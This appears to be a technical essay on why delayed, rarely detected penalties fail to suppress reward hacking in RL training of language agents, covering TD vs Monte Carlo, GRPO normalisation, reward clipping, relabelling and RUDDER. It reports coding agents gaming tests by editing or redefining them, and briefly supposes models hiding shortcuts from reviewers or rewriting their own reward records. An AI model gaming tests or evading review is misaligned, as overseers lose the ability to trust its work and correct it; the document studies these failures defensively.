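The alternative to passing estimates back is to wait until the rollout ends and credit each act with everything that followed it. This is the Monte Carlo method. Ramesh, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, write the choice between the two methods as one formula:

G(t) = r + γλ G(t+1) + (1 − λ) γ V(s′)

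At λ = 0, which is one-step TD, the learner relies on its estimate of the next state's value. At λ = 1 it uses the full return, so a penalty 100 steps after an act counts directly in the estimate of that act's value, with the correct discount of γ^100.

The full return also contains every other piece of luck along the way. *RUDDER* gives its variance, written here as σ²:

σ²(s, a) = Var[r] + γ² ( E[σ²(s′, a′)] + Var[Q(s′, a′)] )

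The first term is the randomness in the immediate reward. E[σ²(s′, a′)] is the noise from all later steps, and Var[Q(s′, a′)] comes from chance in which state and action follow. TD replaces the rest of the rollout with a stored estimate, which removes the noise from later steps and so lowers the variance, but introduces bias. With γ = 1, the Monte Carlo return includes the later noise without any discounting.

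Arjona-Medina and colleagues also count how many earlier estimates a single noisy step disturbs. Let N(t) be the number of states the agent can reach at time *t*, c(t) the average number of states at time t − 1 that lead to a given state at time *t*, and n(t) the number of disturbed states at time *t*. Going backwards from a single noisy state at step *k*,

n(t − 1) = N(t − 1) × [1 − (1 − c(t) / N(t − 1))^n(t)]

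The total number of affected estimates is the sum of these. For short delays it exceeds c̄^k, where c̄ is the geometric mean of the c(t), so it grows exponentially. With c̄ = 3, noise ten steps after the opening affects more than 59,000 estimates. Once the noise has spread to almost every state the agent can reach, the total grows only linearly, with each further step adding the average number of reachable states. In the paper's test on a grid with delays of 5 to 30 steps, the number of estimates with a variance above a fixed threshold did increase exponentially.

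In the previous section's example, the coding agent had to take 16 shortcuts before the average penalty clearly exceeded the gain, at a detection rate of 0.5 and P = 2.5. If the agent also gains or loses 0.25 at random on each of the 100 steps between the shortcut and the penalty, this adds 6.25 to the variance of the return, which was about 1.56 from the penalty alone. The number of shortcuts needed then rises from 16 to 80, even though the penalty carries the same weight as before.

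If those 100 steps were entirely predictable, they would add no noise and the number would stay at 16. Ramesh and colleagues build on this by using full returns through the predictable stretches of a rollout and estimates where chance enters. The length of a penalty's delay therefore matters less than how predictable the steps during it are. Arjona-Medina and colleagues remark that Monte Carlo estimates solve the grid task with the misleading opening very fast, although TD struggles with it.

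### Tests that move the reward to the end

An older experiment by Srivastava and colleagues shows how badly standard algorithms can perform when rewards are delayed. They took several standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft, and withheld all reward until the last step of each episode, without changing the total. This also made the tasks partially observable, because the state no longer showed how much reward the agent had accumulated.

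With ordinary rewards, both of the established algorithms tested on the landing task had solved it. With delayed rewards, the established algorithms became unstable or very slow, or failed, across the tasks. On the landing task, the one good result came from A2C, an algorithm that combines a policy with a value estimate, when it looked 20 steps ahead before relying on that estimate. Very few of the settings searched succeeded even then, and looking 50 or 100 steps ahead did not work. This would be expected if too short a horizon leaves the bias in place and too long a horizon lets in too much noise. Adding a memory network to another algorithm did not help either.

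The method proposed in the 2019 study, which trains an agent to produce the actions that led to a requested total reward, kept much of its performance when rewards were delayed. The study used small networks and delayed the whole reward, rather than combining an immediate reward with a late penalty. Suppressing a shortcut is harder in one respect, because the agent gets a clear, prompt reward for taking it.

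### Value estimates in language agents

Some systems for training language models use a separate network, the critic, to estimate V(s). Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the best-known algorithm of this kind. It usually computes the advantage of an act at step *t* with a formula called generalised advantage estimation, which Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, give as

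A(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …, where δ(t) = r(t) + γV(s at t+1) − V(s at t)

Each δ measures how much better or worse things turned out than the critic predicted. A good critic can make delay almost harmless here. If it has learned that tampering usually leads to a penalty, its estimate drops as soon as the agent tampers, so δ(t) is negative at that step and the learner doesn't have to wait for the penalty. If the critic hasn't learned this, the negative δ comes only with the penalty, 100 steps later, and 0.2% of it is credited to the tampering.

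Liu and colleagues tested how well critics rank possible actions, using agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. From the same point in a task, they sampled several actions, played each one out several times to find its average return, and checked whether the critic ranked the actions in the same order as those averages. The critic's rankings were better than chance near the end of a task, but close to chance for the third of decisions furthest from the end. Their accuracy rose over training, though not steadily, and the critic's error fell at first and then rose again.

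Those tests concerned success at the task, and a penalty for a conspicuous act such as rewriting a test file may be easier to predict than success. But a critic learns to predict a penalty only from rollouts that receive one, and at a detection rate of 1% very few will. Sparsity and delay therefore each make the other harder to overcome.

### One score for the whole rollout

GRPO, the algorithm from the coding-agent example, has no critic. In its usual form it gives the whole rollout one score, applies no discount, and assigns the same advantage to every token, so a shortcut near the beginning gets the same advantage as one near the end. Delay within the rollout therefore doesn't weaken the penalty, and the break-even penalty returns to g/q.

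A delayed penalty also discourages useful work in the same rollout. In the first example, the one shortcut that the reviewer caught had an advantage of −0.625. If that rollout contains 20,000 tokens and the tampering takes up 200 of them, the other 19,800 also receive −0.625, though they may include a correct diagnosis of the bug and good code. Over many rollouts, the probabilities of the good tokens should recover, because those tokens also appear in successful rollouts without tampering.

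Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured how often such signals conflict. They used GRPO to train the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld, with a single reward for finishing the task, and looked for cases where the agent took the same action in the same state in different rollouts. At the peak, more than 40% of these actions received a positive advantage in one rollout and a negative one in another, depending on what happened afterwards. After the positive and negative advantages cancelled, less than 20% of the learning signal remained.

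The agent trained with a single score completed 76.7% of short tasks, which need at most four steps, and 53.5% of long ones, which need more than seven. This gap could be due to long tasks being harder. But an agent that also received credit for intermediate milestones completed 92.9% of the long tasks, which suggests that many of the failures came from how the single score assigned credit. Even the long tasks are very short compared with those of a coding agent that works for hours.

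How much more experience a longer rollout requires depends on more than its length, so no single multiplier applies everywhere. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running language agents, describes a single final reward as becoming sparser and noisier per step as tasks lengthen. Another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), adds that the noise depends on the baseline, the mix of rollouts and how the actions in a rollout relate to one another. It also cites a case in which agents that received only one score per episode settled into repetitive, safe behaviour. A designer who penalises whole rollouts should watch for this, because a drop in shortcuts may only mean that the agent is doing less of everything.

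### A penalty found after the rollout

The detection rate *q* in the break-even formula counts only shortcuts caught before the algorithm uses the rollout. Suppose automatic checks catch one shortcut in ten before the update, and human reviewers find another four in ten over the following month. The designer then knows of half the shortcuts, and a detection rate of 0.5 would put the break-even penalty at 1.25. But only the tenth caught by the automatic checks are penalised in the update, so *q* is 0.1 and the break-even penalty is still 6.25. A penalty of 2 would therefore fail in training, even though it exceeds the break-even value calculated from the designer's records.

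A designer can feed the late findings back into training, as a later section describes, but by then the policy has changed. The policy gradient is designed for rollouts from the current policy, not an earlier one. The agent may also now tamper in some other way, in which case a penalty on the old rollout mostly discourages a method it no longer uses. Finally, a late penalty must undo the updates that rewarded the shortcut in the meantime, whereas a prompt penalty would only have had to prevent them.

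Late penalties could arguably work even before they are used in any training update. A capable model might choose its actions by predicting their final score. If it expected its designers to review old rollouts and lower the scores of those that cheated, it might avoid cheating, much as a taxpayer may file honestly for fear of an audit years later.

For this to happen, the model would have to pursue reward as a goal, believe that the later review will happen, and care about reward that comes after the rollout ends. The last condition is the most doubtful. If every update uses only the score at the end of the rollout, training gives no advantage to a model that cares about anything later. The model would have to develop that concern as a side effect, or because designers had fed late penalties back into training often enough that caring about them raised its reward. A model that did care would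 also have a reason to hide the shortcut from later reviewers. For now, a designer has no good reason to count an expected penalty as part of *q*.

### Delayed punishment in rats

Experiments on animals can distinguish anticipating a punishment from being deterred by it. In *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting* (2019), Liley, Gabriel and colleagues let ten male and ten female rats choose between two levers. One gave a single food pellet, and the other gave three pellets and a mild foot shock every time. Within each session, the delay before the shock rose from 0 to 16 seconds, and a final block had no shock.

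| Delay before the shock | Males choosing the punished lever | Females choosing the punished lever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 18% | 9% |
| 4 seconds | 29% | 24% |
| 8 seconds | 43% | 33% |
| 12 seconds | 61% | 36% |
| 16 seconds | 79% | 42% |
| No shock | 83% | 45% |

An immediate shock lowered the male rats' choice of the larger reward by 65 percentage points compared with no shock, but a shock delayed by 16 seconds lowered it by only 4. The rats still seem to have expected the delayed shock, because they moved less while waiting for it than after pressing the safe lever.

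The last row of the table casts doubt on Liley and colleagues' conclusion that females discount delayed punishment less than males. Three of the ten females avoided the larger reward even when it carried no shock, which kept the females' average choice of that reward low throughout. Relative to each sex's choices without a shock, a 16-second delay removed about 90% of the deterrent effect in females and about 93% in males.

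The delays always increased in the same order within a session, so some of the change could reflect shifts in the rats' hunger or habits during the session. Solinas, Lardeux and colleagues (2024), in *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior*, addressed this by testing one delay per session and giving two groups of 24 male rats the delays in different orders. The order made no significant difference. Each lever press brought a sugar pellet and a shock, and the shocks grew longer as the rat kept pressing. The rats pressed about 22 times per session when the shock was immediate. A 3-second delay did not change this significantly, but presses rose to about 48 at 6 seconds and 51 at 12. The total electric charge the rats accepted increased from 0.97 to 8.17 millicoulombs.

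The delayed shock still had some effect, since the same rats pressed about 122 times in sessions without shocks. Individual rats also differed greatly. Solinas and colleagues divided them by how much immediate shock they would tolerate. The more tolerant half accepted significantly more shock when it was delayed by 3 seconds, while the more sensitive half did so only at 12 seconds. The sensitive rats also pressed less in later sessions without shocks.

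In both studies the shock followed every punished press and the rats had only a few acts to connect it with, so the loss of deterrence came from delay alone. The rate of that loss does not carry over to machines. A rat's 16 seconds correspond to no particular number of steps, and a GRPO learner with one undiscounted score per rollout would show no such decline within the rollout. Reinforcement learners also normally apply the same γ to reward and punishment, whereas Liley and colleagues found no correlation between how steeply a rat discounted delayed shocks and how steeply it discounted delayed food.

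In a further ten days of training, a light above the punished lever came on when the rat pressed it and stayed on until the shock. The rats then discounted the delayed shock significantly less. They had already had weeks of practice without the light, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The finding still has a close counterpart in the mathematics, because one-step TD needs a signal that lasts from the act to the penalty to connect the two.

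## What the training algorithm does to a penalty before learning from it

The break-even formula assumes that the learner loses the full P every time the detector flags a shortcut. But many training algorithms clip or rescale rewards before using them, to limit the size of updates, and this shrinks rare, large penalties. A penalty of 125 in the reward function can therefore have little more effect than a penalty of 20.

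### Reward clipping

In 2013, DeepMind's DQN used deep reinforcement learning to learn Atari video games from screen images. During training, it counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1. Scores vary enormously between games, and this common scale let the researchers use one learning rate for all of them. It also meant that a large penalty had the same effect as a small one.

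Suppose an engineer trains the coding agent with each step's reward clipped to between −1 and 1, and the penalty arrives as a separate step after the test score. Clipping limits the penalty to 1, so the average penalty per shortcut is at most the detection rate, *q*, and the shortcut stops increasing the agent's average reward only if *q* exceeds 0.625. At a detection rate of 0.1, no single penalty is large enough. If the penalty falls on the same step as the test score, the reward can drop from 1 to −1, a loss of 2, and a detection rate above 0.3125 is enough. The engineer could also get around the cap by giving a reward of −1 on each of several steps, which would take seven steps at *q* = 0.1.

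### Dividing by the spread of the group

Language-model training more often rescales whole groups of rollouts. In full, GRPO's advantage for a rollout with reward *r* is

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation here is the population version, as defined in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Some software uses the sample version, which makes the figures below about 3% smaller for groups of sixteen. All the advantages for the coding agent are original calculations from this formula, not published results.

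If all sixteen rollouts in a group use the shortcut and the reviewer catches one, the caught rollout earns 1 − P and the others earn 1, where P is the penalty. The caught rollout is 15P/16 below the mean, the others are P/16 above it, and the standard deviation is about 0.242P. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels P, so the caught rollout has an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others +0.26, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 1,000.

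The fifteen uncaught shortcuts together receive an advantage of +3.87, which exactly offsets the caught one's −3.87, so the group produces no net push away from the shortcut. The update instead discourages whatever set the caught rollout apart from the others, which may be only the detail that got it caught (a danger discussed in a later section). Such groups are common once the agent takes the shortcut almost every time. At a rate of 99%, about 85% of groups of sixteen consist entirely of shortcuts.

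*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts per group, the formula keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The higher-scoring rollout gets +1 and the other gets −1. The penalty's size then affects only which rollout scores higher.

In mixed groups, the advantages still depend somewhat on P. The next table uses the earlier group of eight shortcuts and eight honest attempts, three of which pass. The last column is the sum of the eight shortcuts' advantages, which is the net push toward the shortcut.

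| Penalty | Caught shortcut | Uncaught shortcut or honest pass | Honest failure | Sum over the eight shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None caught | – | +0.67 | −1.48 | +5.39 |
| One caught, P = 1 | −1.29 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +4.13 |
| One caught, P = 5 | −3.59 | +0.51 | −0.31 | 0 |
| One caught, P = 20 | −3.86 | +0.33 | +0.12 | −1.57 |
| One caught, P = 200 | −3.87 | +0.27 | +0.24 | −2.02 |

The push reaches zero at P = 5, the break-even penalty for one catch in eight. Above that, increasing the penalty soon has little effect. Raising P from 20 to 200 takes the sum only from −1.57 to −2.02, and it can never go below −2.07. The difference between honest success and honest failure also nearly disappears. At P = 200 their advantages are 0.27 and 0.24, so the update reinforces honest failures almost as strongly as honest successes, and the agent learns almost nothing from that group about writing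 working code.

A group with one catch can therefore push the policy away from the shortcut by at most 2.07, while a group with no catches pushes it toward the shortcut by 5.39. If the detector catches each shortcut independently, even an unlimited penalty suppresses the shortcut in such groups only when the detection rate q is above about 13%. At q = 0.1, where a penalty of 6.25 should be enough, the average push toward the shortcut is still 0.93 per group however large the penalty P becomes. At q = 0.01 it is 4.8, only 11% less than with no penalty.

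The required detection rate is higher while the shortcut is rare. If one rollout in sixteen takes the shortcut and six of the fifteen honest attempts pass, the shortcut gets +1.13 when the reviewer misses it and at worst −3.87 when the reviewer catches it, so the detection rate has to be about 23%. Larger groups lower the required rate because they are more likely to include at least one caught shortcut. With 64 rollouts in the same proportions as the table, it falls from 13% to about 5%.

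Capping the normalised advantage weakens the penalty further. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026), which trains a small model to guess the next words of a larger one, clips each normalised advantage to a fixed range. With a cap of 2, the caught rollout in the all-shortcut group would get −2 instead of −3.87, while the fifteen others would keep their combined +3.87. The group would then push the agent toward the shortcut by 1.87, even though one rollout was caught.

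### How the penalty's weight gets distorted

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Overthinker's DIET*, derived a more general version of this result while training a model to give shorter answers. They start from a reward equal to the task score minus α times a length penalty, where α is the weight the designer chooses. If the two parts are roughly independent within a group, normalisation turns α into an effective weight of

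α / √(σ²(task) + α² σ²(penalty))

where σ²(task) and σ²(penalty) are the variances of the two parts within the group. When the task scores hardly vary, because the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, the first variance is close to zero. The effective weight is then 1/σ(penalty), and α has cancelled out. For pass-or-fail scores the task variance is greatest when half the attempts pass, so the penalty is weakest on tasks of medium difficulty.

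A penalty that applies to one rollout in sixteen has a standard deviation of 0.242 before weighting. On a task the agent passes half the time, the formula gives an effective weight of 1.80 for α = 1, 4.05 for α = 10 and 4.13 for α = 100. Raising α from 1 to 10 therefore more than doubles the effective weight, but raising it from 10 to 100 adds only 2%. The formula assumes that the penalty is independent of whether the agent passes the test. This is false of a penalty for shortcuts, since every shortcut passes, but the exact figures in the table level off in the same way.

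A designer also cannot get round this by increasing the rewards and penalties on particular tasks. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that a multiplier shared by all answers to a prompt also scales the standard deviation of their rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Doubling both the reward and the penalty on tasks that involve live servers, for example, would change nothing. Normalisation also interferes with the relative weights of several penalties. According to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), adding weighted penalties together before normalisation gives them a shared denominator, so changing the weight of one also changes how much the others contribute.

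### Small signals become large ones

Normalisation that shrinks a large penalty also magnifies a tiny one. If a group's rewards are otherwise identical, a penalty of 0.01 produces the same −3.87 as a penalty of 1,000.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on this effect, using a small bonus rather than a penalty. Wang used GRPO to train language agents with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the household tasks of ALFWorld. The agent earned 10 points for success, plus a bonus, weighted by λ = 0.1, when its predictions of its next observation became more accurate. The bonuses could total at most 0.1 per episode, or 1% of the reward for success.

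On hard tasks, though, every rollout in a group often fails, and the bonus is then the main difference between them. Wang writes the reward in such a group as R = C + λs − p, where C is the shared task reward, *s* the accumulated improvement in prediction and *p* a small penalty for invalid actions. If the bonus accounts for most of the variation, the advantage approaches

(s − mean of s) / standard deviation of s

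and λ has vanished. If the penalty for invalid actions accounts for most of it, the advantage depends only on *p*, and λ has vanished again. A smaller λ helps only once the bonus no longer dominates.

The training results matched the algebra. The agents learned to stay in situations they could predict, until their predictions were perfect and their success rate was near zero. Runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed to final success rates of 0% to 1%, compared with 49.5% without the bonus. Turning off the division after the collapse did not restore performance.

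The runs without the bonus also had the penalty of up to 0.1 for invalid actions, under the same normalisation, and none of them collapsed. So magnification does not necessarily ruin training when the agent should avoid the penalised act anyway. False alarms are a greater worry. Wang also tried a random signal that varied as much as the bonus but that the agent could not influence, and success fell to 23.4%. A false alarm in a uniform group has a similar effect. If all sixteen rollouts solve a task honestly and the detector flags one, that rollout gets −3.87 and supplies everything the agent learns from the group. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, at least one rollout is wrongly flagged in 39% of such groups, and reducing P does not weaken the effect.

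### Leaving out the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract only the group mean. One catch in the mixed group then changes the sum over the shortcuts from 2.5 to 2.5 − P/2, which has no lower limit as P grows. At q = 0.1 the average is 2.5 − 0.4P, which reaches zero at P = 6.25, the same value the break-even formula gives.

In the prediction experiment, this change alone raised success from 1.0% to 51.6%, slightly above the 49.5% of the ordinary run with no bonus. A run with neither bonus nor division reached 52.6%, so the improvement came from changing the normalisation, and the prediction bonus contributed nothing useful. Wang also tried keeping the division but dropping groups in which every rollout failed. This prevented the collapse, but success reached only 39.6%. Most of these comparisons use a single run per condition, so the smaller differences might be noise, although the difference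 between 1.0% and 51.6% is much too large to be.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, also removed the division, because it amplifies noise when rewards take many slightly different values. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards. The noisiest updates therefore come from prompts whose rollouts all score about the same, which provide the least to learn from.

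*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the group's standard deviation, arguing that it works as an adaptive step size. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the update is proportional to the standard deviation with the division and to its square without it. A group with one pass in sixteen therefore has about half the influence of an evenly split group if the algorithm divides, and just under a quarter if it doesn't. Without the division, the agent learns more slowly from rare successes on hard tasks. Wang accepts the step-size argument in general but thinks it doesn't hold when a minor signal supplies most of a group's variation. A rare penalty in a group of near-identical scores is one such case.

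A group made up entirely of shortcuts still produces no net push, because subtracting the mean makes its advantages sum to zero. A penalty of 125 also now reaches the update at full size, so if one shortcut in such a group is caught, its advantage is about −117. This causes a very large update unless a later safeguard reduces it.

### Normalising reward and penalty separately

DIET's own remedy keeps the division but applies it to each part first:

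A = A(task) − α · A(penalty)

The algorithm normalizes each part of the reward separately, subtracting that part's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It applies the designer's weights afterwards, so this normalization doesn't cancel them.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with eight rollouts per mathematics problem. At every penalty setting they plotted, the model stayed more accurate as its answers got shorter than it did when they combined the reward and penalty before normalising. The full method, which also relaxes the penalty on hard problems and varies it over time, cut the average answer from 10,280 to 6,097 tokens, while accuracy rose slightly from 48.6% to 50.2%. Without separate normalisation, the full method performed so poorly that they left it off their graph. The weight again controlled how strongly the penalty acted. In a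 simpler variant, raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut answers from 5,988 to 2,194 tokens and accuracy from 48.0% to 39.2%.

For the coding agent, the task part contributes +5.39 toward the shortcut in every mixed group. The penalty part contributes −2.07α if the group has one catch and nothing if it has none, so a large enough α can always outweigh the task part on average. The required α is about 3.9 at a detection rate of 0.1 and about 33 at 0.01. P still cancels, so raising it without changing α has no effect. When α is 33, a catch gives every other rollout in the group a bonus of more than 8, which far exceeds the difference between passing and failing. Separate normalisation makes suppression possible on average, but it doesn't make rare catches less noisy.

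Normalising the task reward and the penalty separately also preserves the difference between a caught shortcut and an honest failure. At P = 1, both earn a total of 0, so both have an advantage of −1.29 in the table. With separate normalisation and a weight of 1, the honest failure gets −1.23 and the caught shortcut −3.20.

*GDPO* (2026) uses the same approach for any number of rewards, then normalises the total again across the whole batch. When a model was trained to call software tools, it scored better than with GRPO on both correct calls and correct formatting. The final normalisation divides every group in the batch by the same number, so it keeps the balance between groups with and without a catch. If many batches have no catch, the cap returns in a weaker form, because a batch with a huge penalty gets scaled down and the others don't.

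The prediction experiment suggests that separate normalisation does not always solve the problem. Wang normalised the prediction bonus separately and gave it a small weight. The agents did not collapse, but two runs still finished below their baselines. Separate normalisation still scales the bonus to a standard size in every group where it varies at all, and the small weight only limits the damage. *GDPO* combined rewards that were each worth pursuing, whereas the prediction bonus rewarded agents for something useless. A penalty with many false alarms may well behave more like the prediction bonus.

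One refinement would be harmful for sparse penalties. The method in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* normalises each reward separately, then reduces the weight of any reward whose average is already close to its maximum. On mathematics problems, this improved correctness over *GDPO* in 12 of 15 comparisons. But if a designer enters the penalty as a score of 1 for unflagged rollouts and 0 for flagged ones, half the rollouts use the shortcut, and the detector catches 1% of those, the average score is 0.995. At the method's ordinary setting, the penalty would then keep only 1/200 of its weight, because so few rollouts are flagged.

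### Changing the reward before normalisation

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, argue for the opposite order. Despite its name, their Advantage Modification method changes the reward and then normalises as usual, so the group's mean and standard deviation reflect the penalised rewards.

They adapted the coding setting of Wong and colleagues, in which a model can redefine the function that tests it. To build a detector, they wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the speaker is taking an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the differences in the model's internal activations. This gives a direction along which they can score each rollout. They standardise the scores within the group as *z* and penalise only rollouts with an above-average score. (The paper says it takes the score at the end of the prompt, which would be identical across the group, so it presumably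 means the end of the rollout.)

One version subtracts αz from the reward. The other multiplies the reward by 1 − α·S(z), where S(z) rises from 0.5 at z = 0 toward 1. With α = 2, the share of test answers that hacked the tests changed as follows.

| Model | No penalty | Subtracting | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 64.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 47.8% | 15.1% |

With the multiplying version, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of test problems honestly, up from 1.2% without a penalty. A model trained with no access to the tests solved 15.2%.

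Wu and Tang attribute the difference to the multiplier reducing the reward of high-reward hacks the most. The break-even arithmetic suggests, more specifically, that what matters is whether a penalised hack still earns more than an honest failure. A successful hack earns 3.5 and an honest failure 0.5. For a rollout with z = 1, subtracting 2 leaves the hack with 1.5, still three times what an honest failure earns. Multiplying with α = 2 takes it to about −1.6. With α = 1 the multiplier can't go below zero, and the same hack keeps about 0.9. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2 and then levelled off. The rate dropped where hacking starts to earn less than failing, and the levelling off is what group normalisation would produce.

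This success is consistent with the case for separate normalisation. About half the rollouts in a typical group score above average, so the penalty is frequent and the cap on any single advantage hardly matters. A different weakness is that when every rollout in a group is a hack, the method does not penalise those with below-average scores.

A designer with a sparse penalty could instead normalise only the task reward and subtract the unnormalised penalty from the advantage. In the mixed group, this restores the break-even formula, except that the break-even penalty is divided by the standard deviation of the task scores (0.46 here), which raises it from 6.25 to 13.5 at q = 0.1. In a group where every rollout takes the shortcut, the uncaught rollouts would get an advantage of zero instead of a small positive one, so a catch would count against the shortcut. The experiments above all used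 signals that scored every rollout, so they don't show how stable training would be with rare, large subtractions.

### Limits on the update itself

Even when a penalty remains after normalisation, GRPO and PPO usually stop lowering a token's probability once it has fallen by a set proportion, often 20%, relative to the policy that produced the rollout. When the algorithm reuses a batch for several updates, this limits how much it can learn from one detected instance of the behaviour, however large the penalty.

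Engineers also commonly clip the gradient, which gives the direction and size of an update. If it exceeds a maximum length, they scale the whole gradient down to that length. Suppose batches without a catch push the agent toward the shortcut at half the maximum, and batches with a catch push it away at the maximum. The two balance when a third of the batches contain a catch. If fewer do, raising P does not help, and clipping also shrinks whatever else the agent might have learned from the batches with a catch.

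Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. With common settings (0.9 for the average gradient and 0.999 for its square), an isolated gradient spike moves a parameter about as far as 32 ordinary steps, however large the spike is. The spike also inflates the divisor for hundreds of updates. After a spike a thousand times the usual gradient, the next ordinary updates are about 32 times smaller, which slows the learning of both the shortcut and honest work. If catches come every few updates, the divisor stays fairly steady and the balance between reward and penalty is preserved. The distortion is serious mainly when catches are hundreds of updates apart.

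## Bringing a late penalty back to the act and keeping it learned

Penalties for rarely caught behaviour lose much of their effect before they reach the update, so making a penalty more frequent usually helps more than making it larger. A shortcut that a reviewer finds weeks late is still useful, because the designer can use the record of what the agent did to correct an old reward, work out which step was to blame, or train a model to spot the next case sooner. The designer can also avoid the delay by judging an act's likely consequences before the update.

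### Correcting stored rewards

The most direct technique is relabelling. The designer stores every rollout with its reward, lowers a rollout's reward when a reviewer later finds a shortcut in it, and trains on that rollout again.

The new update has to reverse the old one as well as add the penalty. In the usual group of sixteen rollouts, all eight shortcuts went unnoticed, and an algorithm that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation gave each one an advantage of +0.3125. If a reviewer finds one of them a month later and the penalty P is 1, its advantage should have been −0.625, so the correction is −0.9375. The penalty also lowers the group mean, so the advantage of each of the other fifteen rollouts should rise by 0.0625. The designer therefore has to keep records of whole groups, including the rollouts that took no shortcut.

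A reviewer can use one finding to correct many rewards. For example, once a reviewer knows that agents have been overwriting a certain helper file, a search of the archive may turn up hundreds of rollouts in which they did this.

The main weakness of relabelling is the mismatch between the stored rollouts and the current policy. Importance sampling corrects for it by giving each stored act a weight:

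w = π_now(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

If the agent took the shortcut half the time when the rollout was stored and takes it 5% of the time now, a stored shortcut gets an importance weight of 0.1. If the agent has since switched to a different way of cheating, examples of the old one get weights near zero. The update limits in PPO and GRPO can also block the correction entirely if the shortcut has become much less likely since the rollout.

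The weight for a whole rollout is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, which makes it very unstable. If each of 200 tokens has become 2% more likely, the product is about 52, and if each has become 2% less likely, it is 0.018. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) says that rare events make importance sampling prone to large variance. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the choices that came before it, since later choices cannot affect it. This does little for a penalty at the end of a rollout, because every choice came before it.

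A cleaner option that takes more compute is to go back to a saved copy of the model from before the shortcut spread and repeat the training with a detector that catches the shortcut. The rollouts are then fresh, and there is little to undo. This works only if the designer can turn the late finding into an automatic check, and it discards all the training since the copy was saved.

Relabelling might also lead a capable model to care about later audits. Ajeya Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures* considers training a powerful model with human feedback on many kinds of task. In the online discussion of the essay, one argument was that repeated edits select for acts whose reward is high after the last edit, so a model that could take control of the computers holding its reward records would have a reason to accept low rewards now and rewrite them later. One reply was that this assumes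 the model values reward, or something that depends on reward, and that a model that valued not harming people instead would gain nothing from editing its score. Nobody in the discussion had an experiment to settle this, but storing the reward records where the agent cannot write to them is an easy precaution.

### Crediting each step with the change in the forecast

Relabelling corrects a rollout's score without showing which step lowered it. The redistribution method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed in *RUDDER* is designed to find that step. They train a network on completed rollouts to predict the final return from the whole sequence of states and acts. In the version they prefer, the network makes a forecast after every step, and each step's new reward is the change in the forecast:

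new reward at step t = forecast after step t − forecast after step t − 1

Suppose the coding agent's penalty is 2.5 and its detection rate is 0.5. Shortcuts then earn −0.25 on average and honest attempts earn 0.375. If half the rollouts take the shortcut, a well-trained network initially forecasts 0.0625. The table shows a rollout that a reviewer catches.

| Step | What happens | Forecast after the step | New reward |
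|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the task and the failing test | 0.0625 | +0.0625 |
| 2 | It edits the test | −0.25 | −0.3125 |
| 3 | It runs the test, which passes | −0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | It writes a summary | −0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | It submits, and the reviewer catches the edit | −1.5 | −1.25 |

The new rewards add up to −1.5, the same as the original return. If the reviewer had missed the edit, the return would have been 1 and the last step would have earned +1.25, but step 2 would still have earned −0.3125. Whether the reviewer catches the edit changes only the reward for the submission, and this effect averages out to zero. An agent that starts an honest repair at step 2 raises the forecast to 0.375 and earns +0.3125. The two choices therefore differ by 0.625, which is the average penalty of 1.25 minus the shortcut's gain of 0.625. Although the reviewer catches only half the shortcuts,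 and only at the end, the new rewards penalise every shortcut at the step where the agent takes it.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same because the totals do not change. They also show that, in an ideal redistribution, each step's expected reward is the difference between its Q-value and that of the step before, and the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. The learner can then judge an act by averaging its immediate reward, without the bias or noise that delay usually brings.

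Redistribution cannot make up for a penalty that is too small. If the detection rate falls to 0.1 and P stays at 2.5, shortcuts earn 0.75 on average, and editing the test raises the forecast from 0.5625 to 0.75. The method then gives the edit an immediate, reliable reward of +0.1875. Like a critic, the network also needs examples of penalised rollouts, although it can train on each one many times.

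The paper calls another difficulty "explaining away". If the last state records everything that matters, for example in a log that lists the edited test, the network can base its forecast on that state alone. The forecast then stays at 0.0625 until the submission, where it changes by −1.5625, so the edit receives none of the penalty.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that their method learned artificial tasks with delayed rewards much faster than Monte Carlo estimation and exponentially faster than TD with eligibility traces. Adding it to PPO also raised scores on Atari games, most noticeably in those with delayed rewards.

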